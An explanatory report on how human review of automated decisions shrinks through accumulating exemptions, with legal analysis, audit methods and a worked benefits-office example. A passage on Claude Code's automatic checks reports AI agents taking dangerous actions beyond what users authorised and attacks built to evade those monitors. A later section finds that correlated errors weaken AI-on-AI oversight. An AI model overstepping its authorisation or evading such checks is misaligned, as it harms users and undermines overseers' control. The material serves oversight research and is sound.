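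In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors by understating how much its drive-through ordering software relied on people. Presto had said that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The same reasoning could apply to a company that exaggerates human involvement, if the exaggeration matters to investors.

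In Europe, a false claim of human review can break the GDPR directly, because organisations have to tell people about solely automated decisions. The Dutch fine against Uber was partly for failing to give drivers enough information. An organisation that exempts a category of decisions from review without updating its privacy notice may breach the GDPR twice, by automating the decisions without a valid exception and by failing to disclose them.

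### A lender that exempts one category at a time

A hypothetical lender in the EU receives 10,000 loan applications a month. At first, software recommends an answer and an employee decides every case. The table shows what happens as the lender changes this arrangement.

| Change | Applications staff review | Position under Article 22 | What should prompt an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original design) | 10,000 | Doesn't apply if the review is meaningful | – |
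| Software approves 2,000 small loans | 8,000 | Probably applies to those approvals | The new routing rule |
| Software refuses the 1,500 lowest scores | 6,500 | Applies to those refusals | The new routing rule |
| Staff get one minute per case instead of ten | 6,500 | May apply to everything, if review has become a token gesture | Nothing obvious |
| A new model puts 1,000 more applicants in the lowest group | 5,500 | Applies to 1,000 more refusals | The new model, if anyone checks its effect on routing |

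The law sets no threshold for the share of decisions that must be reviewed, so the legal position changes with the first significant decision that skips review. A lender that reviews 99% of applications still needs an exception for the other 1%. But it could stop reviewing address changes altogether without affecting its position under Article 22, even if they made up half of its decisions, because they rarely have a significant effect.

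In the UK, the same lender could openly let software approve the small loans and refuse applicants with the lowest scores, as long as it provided the safeguards and didn't use sensitive data. In California, it would have to give notice and consider whether applicants could opt out. The cut in review time is awkward everywhere, because the review may stop being meaningful at some point as the time falls from ten minutes to one, and nobody has to approve a new setting or sign a form when that happens.

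Several laws require organisations to update their risk assessments. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks of certain kinds of data use in advance and review that assessment at least when the risk changes. The 2018 guidelines add that the assessment should record how much humans are involved and at what stage. The lender's original assessment would therefore contain the promise of full review, and the first exemption would make it wrong.

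Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, public bodies, lenders and some insurers will also have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to describe the human oversight, and a deployer that "considers" that something has changed must update it. Because this duty depends on the deployer's own judgement, a deployer that doesn't check for changes won't have to update the assessment.

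California has the most specific rule. A business must review its risk assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, including one that makes a safeguard less effective. If the lender listed human review as a safeguard, exempting 1,500 refusals from review would clearly be a material change. A gradual loss of attention among reviewers would arguably be one too, but it may have no specific date from which to count the 45 days.

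All these duties depend on somebody noticing that human review has shrunk. None of them requires the lender to calculate what share of decisions people actually review, measure what share of errors the reviewers catch, or compare the current arrangement with the original design.

### Does mandatory review protect people?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, Green argued, the requirement gives governments false confidence to adopt flawed systems and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq questions the preference for human decisions more generally, since people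 are also biased and inconsistent. Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

The experiments on reviewers support much of Green's argument about performance, but a legal right to human involvement has uses besides catching errors. It lets people present facts that the software never had, such as the closed road that explains an Uber driver's detour, and it gives them a claim they can enforce. The drivers who sued Uber won on this point because the company had to show that its checks were more than symbolic, and it couldn't. Without the rule, Uber would have had no reason to produce evidence about its reviewers.

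Huq's alternative is also hard for the people affected to check. Someone who receives a refusal can tell whether a person was willing to listen, but not whether a model is well calibrated. They would depend on a regulator or auditor with access to the system, and the record of the public registers suggests that such access is often poor.

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then get a public body's approval. These requirements would have stopped some of the worst arrangements at the start, because the agency would have had to test its reviewers and publish the result. They would do less about gradual exemptions. A system could pass the test with careful reviewers in its first year, lose them in its third, and stay approved unless the approval expired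 and the agency had to repeat the test.

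## How does comparing the original design with current operations reveal the gap?

An internal auditor, a regulator or a manager who has just taken over the system can expose the gap by comparing the human review that managers first approved with what the system does now, and then explaining every difference. Most of the work is counting decisions and reading settings, so it doesn't require knowing how the AI model works.

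An invented benefits office uses AI to make 10,000 decisions a month. According to its policy, a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, and the monthly figure in its review software is always 100%. By November 2026, people review only 2,200 of the 10,000. No manager at the office knows this number, and the investigator has to work it out from the records.

### What auditors already do

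Accountants have a well-developed way to make this comparison. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of American public companies, covers tests of a company's controls, which are safeguards such as a second signature on large payments. The auditor tests a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or detect serious errors if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed, and tests its operation by finding out whether people do carry it out that way. Giving reviewers 30 seconds for a 40-page medical file is a bad design, however faithfully they follow it. Allowing 15 minutes is a reasonable design, but it isn't operating if the reviewers never open the file.

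The standard also ranks ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. The bank's compliance officer only asked the head of refunds whether anything had changed, then signed the document.

The comparison has to start from the arrangement that managers originally approved. Financial auditors, by contrast, mostly test the controls a company has now. They can often ignore a control it has replaced, provided the new one meets the same objectives and has run long enough to test. Anyone who carelessly copied this practice at the benefits office could treat today's routing rules as the design, find that staff review every case the rules send them, and report no gap.

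Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales that never reached the accounts, the auditor can start from shipping documents. Similarly, nobody can find unreviewed decisions by sampling cases from the review software, because it contains only the cases that reached it.

### Comparing event logs with a process model

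Process mining techniques reconstruct what happened to each case from event logs, the time-stamped records that business software keeps. One of them, conformance checking, compares the log with a model of the intended process and identifies where each case departed from it, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. In the benefits office, the model could be a single rule that a person must open the case before payment goes out. The share of decisions that follow this rule is an upper limit on actual coverage, since a person can open a case without examining it.

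In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, Anderson and Reza (2026) apply the idea to software made of many connected services, which they warn can drift from its design as the original designers leave. The designer lists the steps that must happen and the steps that must not, and a program checks every recorded request against the list. They tested this by sending 100,000 requests through a small system to which they had deliberately added three kinds of departure from the design. The program found that 81,088 requests followed the design, which is 81.1%, although the paper reports 79.9%.

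*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) applied the method to purchasing data from a large global bank and found payments without approval and other breaches of the bank's rules. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same data in the usual way and noticed none of these problems. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by the same researchers, argues that event logs are valuable because software records them automatically and independently of the person under audit. In Michigan's MiDAS, for example, the word "batch" in the log contradicted employees' memories of making the decision themselves.

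These studies mostly concern purchases and payments. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) proposes the same check for processes with AI steps, but as a teaching framework, so it is not evidence of how well the check works in a real office.

A departure from the model can be legitimate. The City of Vienna's Court of Audit used process mining to examine purchasing at Wiener Stadtwerke, one of Austria's largest infrastructure groups. Handler and Preslmayr (2023) explain in *Case Study* that 17% of invoiced orders had never received the formal release that normally comes first, but all of them were for office supplies, which didn't need a release.

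The Vienna auditors also wanted to know whether someone had checked each invoice before payment, as the rules required. They couldn't tell, because staff hadn't consistently recorded the checks. They examined all 2,550 cases, but the process was too complicated for them to give a definite percentage that followed the intended route. A benefits office with one rule about review should be easier to measure than a purchasing department with dozens.

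Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, suggest how to deal with each departure. If the auditor can see that it is harmless, it counts as an exception and needs no more work. If it might have an innocent explanation, the auditor tests that explanation. In their illustration, 16% of purchases have no record of goods arriving, perhaps because the company was buying services, so the auditor checks whether each of those purchases was for a service. Any that weren't need another explanation, and a departure that nobody can explain is an anomaly.

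### Recovering the approved design

At the benefits office, the investigator begins with the paper submitted to the approving committee, the committee's minutes, the first risk assessment and the routing settings from the day the system went live. If these disagree, the investigator relies on the settings for what the system did and on the minutes for what the committee thought it was approving.

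The reasons for the design matter as much as the design. Suppose the committee insisted on full review because the model had misread medical letters in a trial. Exempting renewals would do little to undermine that purpose, because they involve no new medical letters. Exempting a backlog of new disability claims would undermine it much more, even if there were fewer claims than renewals.

The investigator should also look for the level of risk the committee accepted. In this office, the paper assumed that reviewers would stop 70% of wrong decisions. The committee expected about 50 wrong decisions a month to take effect despite the review, and set a limit of 75.

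A design can change after approval, sometimes because the law does. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a mostly automated system for penalising job seekers who don't complete required tasks. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that a 2022 law change gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off someone's payment, but nobody updated the system to match for over two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings and restore trust* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman found at least 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024.

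The same comparison can find both the mismatch at the benefits office, where the software changed but the policy didn't, and the one in Australia, where the software wasn't updated after the law changed. The responsible Australian department, DEWR, commissioned a legal review of the decisions and a separate review of the IT system against policy and business rules, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*. DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how the IT reviewers read the legislation, the business rules and the system's logic, and interviewed technical, policy and assurance staff. Reading only the policy or only the software would not have revealed a mismatch between them.

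### Counting decisions where they take effect

Next, the investigator counts every decision that took effect during a month. The count has to come from the system that carries out the decisions, which for awards is the payment system. Refusals produce no payment, so the investigator also needs the system that sends letters or closes claims. Here the two systems contain 8,000 awards and 2,000 refusals.

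If the office supplies the data, the investigator should test whether it is complete, as PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires of auditors who rely on a company's own information. A simple test is to compare the total value of the payments in the file with the amount that left the office's bank account. The Vienna auditors compared their data with the live purchasing system, although they had to ask the audited company for the records.

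One month may not be typical, so it helps to count several, going back to the launch if possible. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade article from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays much the same size. If people reviewed 100 cases a week throughout, coverage would fall from 10% to 2%, but a chart of the number of cases reviewed would not show the drop.

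### Tracing the routing rules and listing the exemptions

The investigator then follows every path a case can take from the model's output to a payment or a letter. At the benefits office, one path leads to a second AI model, which checks the case and marks it "reviewed" in the review software. The software therefore lists 3,000 cases as reviewed for November, but only 2,200 of them have an employee's name attached.

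The text of a routing rule doesn't show how many answers it will send to human review. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the set-up. A hypothetical rule flagged answers with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The same rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the version.

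In Yorke's standard version, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and the unflagged ones were more accurate than the full set (83.6% against 69.6%), so the rule was finding some of the errors. When the model had to reason step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were about as accurate as the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). Part of the difference may be technical, since the score could come from a point in the text before the model's final answer. An office could also take its score from the wrong point, and someone reading the rule wouldn't notice. Running a few hundred old cases through a copy of the live system to check which ones it sends for review is safer than relying on the written rule.

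The order of the rules matters too, because one case can qualify for several exemptions. Suppose the office counts 2,500 decisions under its renewals exemption, but 1,400 of them would also qualify as high-confidence approvals. If the office ended the renewals exemption, only 1,100 decisions would return to reviewers, because the other 1,400 would still be exempt as high-confidence approvals.

For each exemption, the investigator records when it began, who approved it, why, and when it was supposed to end. This information may be scattered across the software's change history, support tickets, emails and minutes. At the benefits office, the search produces the following list:

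| Exemption | Since | Approved by | Reason given | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | March 2024 | Head of operations | Reviewers rarely changed them | None |
| High-confidence approvals | September 2024 | Head of operations | To free reviewers for harder cases | None |
| Small sums | January 2025 | Finance manager | Review cost more than it saved | None |
| Backlog cases | June 2025 | Duty manager | Long queue | September 2025, but still running |
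| Cases checked by a second model | February 2026 | No record | No record | None |

A blank in this list is itself a finding, but "no record" means only that the investigator didn't find one. Somebody may have approved the second model in a meeting without minutes.

### Adding up the effects

The reviewed and exempt decisions should now add up to the total. People reviewed 2,200 decisions and the five exemptions cover 7,800, which makes 10,000. A remainder would suggest an unlisted exemption or cases missing from one of the systems. Matching individual case numbers is better than comparing totals, because a missing case and a duplicate cancel out in a total. Cases that a reviewer approved on 31 October and the office paid on 1 November also need care, because they straddle two months.

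Totals can match even when some cases are mislabeled. The office's list contained only the first four exemptions, which cover 7,000 decisions, and its review software held 3,000 cases marked as reviewed. These also add up to 10,000. An investigator who stopped there would have put human review coverage at 30%. Actual coverage is 22%, because a second model, rather than a person, reviewed 800 of the 3,000 cases.

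The table combines the counts with error rates, which the investigator would normally have to estimate from samples. Auditors would estimate the 30% catch rate separately, for example by planting known errors among the cases that people review.

| Category | Decisions | Share wrong | Wrong decisions | Stopped by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 2,500 | 0.4% | 10 | 0 |
| High-confidence approvals | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0 |
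| Small sums | 1,500 | 1% | 15 | 0 |
| Backlog cases | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 0 |
| Cases checked by a second model | 800 | 1% | 8 | 0 |
| Cases reviewed by a person | 2,200 | 4% | 88 | about 26 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.6% | 161 | about 26 |

Of the 161 wrong decisions, 73 never reach a person. Reviewers stop about 26 of the other 88, so effective coverage is 26 ÷ 161, or 16%. The routing rules are reasonable, since they send reviewers 22% of the decisions but 55% of the errors. The backlog exemption is the obvious weak point. It accounts for 13% of the exempt decisions but 41% of the errors among them.

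The investigator should also calculate actual coverage for each kind of benefit and each outcome, since an average can hide large differences. Suppose people reviewed 1,300 of the 2,000 refusals and 900 of the 8,000 awards. Coverage is 65% for refusals and 11% for awards. The office refuses 700 people a month without human review, which is probably more serious, legally and for the people concerned, than the 22% average suggests.

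Finally, the investigator compares the combined change with the risk that the committee accepted. Assuming the model makes the same number of errors throughout, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions stopped | Wrong decisions taking effect | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved: everything reviewed, 70% caught | 113 | 48 | 70% |
| Now: 2,200 reviewed, 30% caught | 26 | 135 | 16% |
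| Full review restored, 30% caught | 48 | 113 | 30% |
| 2,200 reviewed, 80% caught | 70 | 91 | 44% |

The office now lets through 135 wrong decisions a month, against a limit of 75. Full review would take about four and a half times as many reviewer hours just to keep the catch rate at 30%. Reviewing the same 2,200 cases more carefully would stop more errors, but neither remedy would bring the office within its limit at the catch rates in the table. To meet the limit without changing the routing rules, reviewers would have to catch at least 86 of the 88 errors that reach them. Managers would have to decide separately whether to restore review or change the policy.

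None of the five exemptions would have broken the limit alone. If reviewers still caught 70% of errors, the backlog exemption would have raised the number of errors taking effect from 48 to 69, and the others would have added less. Together, the five raise it to 99. Similarly, the PCAOB standard requires financial auditors to consider whether several weaknesses that affect the same part of the accounts add up to a serious one, even if each is minor. Auditors also judge a weakness by the harm it could reasonably allow, even if none has happened yet.

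How much of the increase from 48 to 135 comes from the exemptions and how much from careless review depends on which the investigator counts first. Starting from the approved arrangement, the exemptions add 51 wrong decisions if they are counted first, and the lower catch rate then adds 35. If the lower catch rate is counted first, it adds 64 and the exemptions add only 22. A head of operations who wants to defend the exemptions will prefer the second calculation, so an honest report gives both, or only the total.

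### What can defeat the comparison

A field marked "reviewed" may not mean that anyone reviewed the case. Some software fills it in when a case closes, or when a reviewer opens a list of 50 cases and clicks once. The investigator can run a dummy case through a test copy of the software without looking at it, then check what the field contains. If the field is "yes" in a real record for a case that closed at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, the software probably filled it in automatically.

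Even a genuine record may leave out what the reviewer had to work with. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission website, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove that the override happened but not what was on the clinician's screen. Another participant, Royce Priem, points out that nobody can reconstruct what the screen showed unless the software saved it at the time. At the benefits office, the investigator may be able to show that 2,200 cases had a reviewer but not that the reviewers could see the claimants' letters.

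Some cases are never counted as decisions. Suppose the benefits office's website automatically closes 1,200 applications a month as incomplete. Those applicants have been turned away, and some of their applications may have been complete, but the closures aren't among the 10,000 decisions. Including them lowers actual coverage from 22% to just under 20%. To find such cases, the investigator starts with the applications received and looks for those with no recorded decision.

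Logs may be missing or unsuitable. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding breaches of the EU's AI Act, lists common faults, including logs that omit some kinds of event, cover only a sample of cases, or don't identify the system's version. Without the version, an investigator can't tell whether coverage fell because of a new model or a new routing rule. Records can also be lost by accident. Yorke ran 17 versions of the experiment in April 2026 but could analyse only eight, because someone deleted the cloud storage that held the raw outputs. If the benefits office has no logs for 2025, the investigator should report that year's coverage as unknown rather than estimate it from the figures for 2024 and 2026.

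The original design may be lost or too vague for comparison. If the only commitment in the approval paper was to "appropriate human oversight", no level of review contradicts it. The investigator can then look for other evidence of what people intended at the time, such as the original budget. Suppose it paid for 12 reviewers, each handling 40 cases a day over 21 working days a month, or 10,080 cases a month in total. If the office expected about 10,000 cases a month, this strongly suggests that it planned to review all of them. The report should present that conclusion as an inference.

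The most common obstacle is that nobody knows the error rate among exempt cases, because nobody checks them. Offices tend to count only the errors they can measure. If the benefits office counted only the 88 errors among reviewed cases, its effective coverage would appear to be 30% instead of 16%. If exempt cases were wrong as often as reviewed ones, there would be 312 more errors, and effective coverage would be below 7%. Until someone samples the exempt cases, the figure could be anywhere from 7% to 30%, or even lower if exempt cases are wrong more often than reviewed ones.

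### Sampling the exempt cases

The investigator draws a separate random sample from each exempt category and has a competent person decide each sampled case again without seeing the AI's answer. Every exempt case must have a chance of selection, because checking only cases that led to complaints would miss most wrong awards. Under the PCAOB rules on evidence, auditors can't apply results from hand-picked items to the remaining items.

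For each category, the estimate is:

estimated wrong decisions = decisions in the category × (errors found ÷ cases sampled)

Suppose the investigator samples 200 cases from each of the five categories. The checkers find one wrong decision among the renewals, one among the high-confidence approvals, two among the small sums, six in the backlog and two among the cases that a second model checked. Scaled up to a full month's cases, these come to 12.5, 10, 15, 30 and 8 wrong decisions. The total is about 76 a month, compared with a true figure of 73 in this invented office.

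The simplest 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 118, and it is rough because it depends on only 12 errors. With 88 errors among the reviewed cases and 26 of them stopped, effective coverage would be between 13% and 22%. That range is too wide to show whether coverage has improved since last year, but it does show that coverage is far below the 70% the committee had assumed.

A small sample with no errors can be falsely reassuring, as can a run of cases without an override. If a sample of 100 has no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 75 wrong renewals a month. Lowering that limit to 0.4% would take about 750 cases with no errors. At 15 minutes each, the 1,000 cases in the example already take 250 hours, so it makes sense to concentrate on categories where an error would do the most harm or where nobody has any idea of the error rate.

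When the file for a sampled case is missing, PCAOB guidance is to ask whether the conclusion would change if all the missing items were wrong. If ten of the 200 backlog files were missing and six of the other 190 were wrong, the estimate would be about 32 wrong decisions a month. Counting the ten as wrong raises it to 80, which is large enough that the investigator should try to find the files. Leaving them out without comment would let someone hide wrong decisions by losing the files on purpose.

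A larger sample won't help if the checkers can't recognise an error. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and it remains even when they examine every item. If the office's guidance contains a mistake about who qualifies, checkers who follow it will approve the AI's wrong decisions. Some checkers should work from the law or come from outside the office. The office should also correct any wrong decisions they find, since each one affects a claimant.

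### Reporting what the comparison found

Before reporting a gap, the investigator should check whether someone approved the change and recorded it elsewhere. The Vienna auditors' 17% would have looked alarming without the rule on office supplies. At the benefits office, the risk committee may have approved the renewals exemption in minutes that the compliance team never received. The policy would still be inaccurate, but the head of operations would have followed the proper procedure. Even if the committee approved one exemption, it may not have approved all five, so the investigator should also ask whether it ever saw a combined figure.

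The report should make it easy to tell which statements come straight from records and which depend on a sample or an interpretation:

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | In November 2026, 10,000 decisions took effect. The records name a human reviewer for 2,200 of them. The policy gives the share reviewed as 100%. |
| Estimate | About 76 of the 7,800 exempt decisions were wrong, with a plausible range of 33 to 118. |
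| Inference | The backlog exemption probably continued because nobody had the job of ending it. |
| Unknown | The investigator found no record of who approved the second model, and no logs from before 2026 show how long reviewers spent on each case. |

Keeping the count separate from the inference about the backlog also protects the investigator. If the head of operations shows that the inference is wrong, the count of 2,200 is still valid. The report shouldn't suggest that anyone lied unless there is evidence that they knew the true figure when they repeated the old one.

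The combined effect belongs at the top of the report. People review 22% of decisions instead of 100%, and review stops about 16% of wrong decisions instead of the 70% the committee assumed. If the report opens with the five exemptions, each with a sensible reason, readers may agree with them one by one and miss the total, as the managers did when they approved them.

The report should go to someone with authority over both the process and the policy. A compliance officer can correct the policy but can't change the routing rules. If the report goes only to compliance, they will probably add a sentence about "risk-based review", which makes the document accurate without anyone deciding whether 135 wrong decisions a month are acceptable. The head of operations can change the routing rules but not the policy, and approved two of the exemptions. At the benefits office, the right recipient is probably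 the chief executive or the committee that approved the original design.

After any decision, somebody should count again using the payment and letter systems, because an instruction to change a system may not have been carried out. In Australia, errors caused another 45 people's payments to be cancelled automatically after the government had introduced a pause, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence.

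## When is an exemption sound, and what stops exemptions from piling up?

Some of the benefits office's five exemptions may be worth keeping. The 2,500 renewals it pays each month without review contain about ten errors, and reviewers there catch 30% of the errors in the cases they check. Reviewing the renewals would therefore stop about three errors a month and, at 40 cases a day, take more than 60 days of reviewers' time.

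### The case for less review

Green, the University of Michigan researcher who criticised oversight mandates in 2022, thinks they require something close to impossible. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks them to spot its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and overriding it can make things worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

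Green also objects that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" instead of the technology. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system should answer for it, and that no amount of checking by detectives could make it fit to use.

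But Green would let software decide mostly or entirely by itself only if tests have shown that it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In that case, too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions. Matching an address to a customer's letter might qualify, but deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment wouldn't, however accurate the software was.

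Anthropic acted on a similar argument in August 2026, when it made automatic checks the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Later versions start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In Anthropic's experiment, the checks blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the human testers stopped 143. The software blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the software missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

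Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. An AI model graded the harm.

The 89% figure also has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial environment, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The checks missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach in an earlier test. They also missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past them, which fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the checks. The catch rate of any reviewer, human or software, depends heavily on which errors the tester includes.

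Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier account of the checks, it wrote that they are "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The experiment supports replacing hurried approval, which most users seem to give, but it didn't test careful approval.

### What a person can add

People sometimes have information that the software lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether they meant that. This knowledge matters most in unfamiliar cases, because nobody could have written a rule for them or included them in a test.

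A person can also listen to an objection and answer for the result. But if the reviewer had 30 seconds and no power to overrule the AI, making them accountable only protects whoever designed the arrangement. It would be more honest to hold responsible the manager who approved the exemption.

Another argument for keeping human reviewers is that a second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric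 Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between different kinds of automated judge.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If one model is wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in about 2.5% of cases, five times as many.

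Choosing a checker from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activity to estimate which claims they accepted. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. In these tests, the models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

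Human reviewers don't necessarily catch what automated checks miss. Anthropic's checks missed 116 of the planted commands, and testers stopped six of those, or 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, the testers would have stopped about 16. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Before keeping a reviewer as a backstop, an organisation should therefore test whether that person catches the errors the software misses, because a good overall catch rate doesn't show this.

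### Five conditions for a sound exemption

The extra harm from an exemption is roughly:

extra harm = decisions exempted × error rate × catch rate × harm per error

The formula includes the catch rate because an exemption lets through only the additional errors that reviewers would have stopped. If reviewers are too hurried to catch anything, the formula gives zero additional errors for exempting everything, and a manager who let review decay could use that result to justify abolishing it. The calculation should therefore also use the catch rate that reviewers could achieve with enough time. For the renewals, using a catch rate of 70% instead of 30% raises the number of additional errors from three a month to seven.

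The first condition for an exemption is an error rate measured independently of past overrides, because even 500 approvals without an override may mean only that reviewers weren't looking. To measure it, competent people should decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's answers.

Second, the harm should be limited and reversible, both for each decision and in total. Suppose the office's exemption for small sums covers payments of up to £100, and 1,500 payments a month qualify. If a faulty update made the office wrongly pay every one, it could cost about £35,000 in a week or £450,000 in three months, so a low limit on each payment offers little protection unless someone notices the fault quickly.

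The third condition is therefore that someone keeps sampling after the exemption begins. If a fault makes 10% of exempt cases wrong, a checker who examines 20 of them a week has an 88% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. If the fault affects only 1%, the chance is 18%, and finding it would probably take several weeks. The sample size should depend on how much damage the office could tolerate before a fault is found.

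The fourth condition is that an appeal reaches a person who can change the result before the harm becomes permanent. The organisation can also learn of problems from appeals, as Michigan's agency could have with MiDAS. But nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received, so finding errors in favourable decisions depends more on sampling.

Finally, the organisation should be open about the change. People who believe that an official examined their case have less reason to ask for a review, so secrecy weakens the appeal process. Openness also lets people challenge the exemption itself, for example on the ground that the law requires a person to decide.

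These five conditions follow from the arithmetic and from how earlier systems failed. No study seems to have tested whether exemptions that meet all five do less harm in practice. At the benefits office, renewals could probably meet them, but the backlog exemption couldn't, because 3% of its decisions are wrong and nobody measured the error rate before it began.

### Controls on the total

Exemptions that are sound individually can together remove too much review. NASA made its quality inspection programmes much smaller and relied on analyses of past risk, which sounds sensible. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Kennedy Space Center cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. Nearly everyone the board interviewed there thought the remaining process was inadequate and difficult to expand. The board didn't blame these cuts for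 the loss of Columbia, but thought such weaknesses could contribute to a future accident.

Expiry dates are meant to stop temporary exemptions from becoming permanent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36% of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that NASA then spent two years examining every waiver in the shuttle programme and cut the number from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands of the waivers had concerned parts that no longer flew, redesigned systems or outdated procedures.

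This is good evidence that exemptions accumulate when nobody has to renew them, but it doesn't prove that expiry dates work. The benefits office's backlog exemption kept running past its end date. The routing rule should therefore include the end date, so that cases go back to reviewers on that date unless a named person renews the exemption with new error figures. Renewal can still become a habit, as it did when NASA waived its O-ring constraint before every flight.

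A cap limits the total effect of small increases that each look acceptable. It can apply to the share of decisions that skip review, which is easy to count, or to the expected harm, which is more useful. Under a cap on volume, 1,000 backlog cases would count for less than 2,500 renewals, although the backlog contains three times as many errors. The benefits office's committee had already limited harm by accepting at most 75 wrong decisions a month. The table applies that limit to the exemptions in the order they began, assuming that reviewers still catch 70% of the errors they see.

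| Exemption added | Wrong decisions in the category | Total wrong decisions taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48 |
| Renewals | 10 | 55 |
| High-confidence approvals | 10 | 62 |
| Small sums | 15 | 73 |
| Backlog cases | 30 | 94 |
| Cases checked by a second model | 8 | 99 |

The cap would have allowed the first three exemptions and blocked the fourth. To make room for the backlog cases, the office would have had to end all three earlier exemptions. But the cap is reliable only if the catch rate used to set it is accurate. At the actual rate of 30%, the office would exceed the limit even if it reviewed everything. There are no published trials of a cap for AI review, so the support for one is arithmetic and professional judgement.

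Someone has to be responsible for all the exemptions together, or each manager will look only at their own part. The board found that no person or office in the shuttle programme's management was responsible for a complete picture of its risks. One safety official was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The board wanted an independent authority to decide on waivers, because programme managers also had to meet budgets and launch dates. It noted that 2.9% of Air Force launches, which an independent organisation verified, had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The rockets and missions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

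American federal agencies already have a version of this control. Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a high-impact system, and the officer must keep a central list of waivers and recertify each one every year. At the benefits office, the owner shouldn't be the head of operations, because that person approved two of the exemptions and has to keep the queue short.

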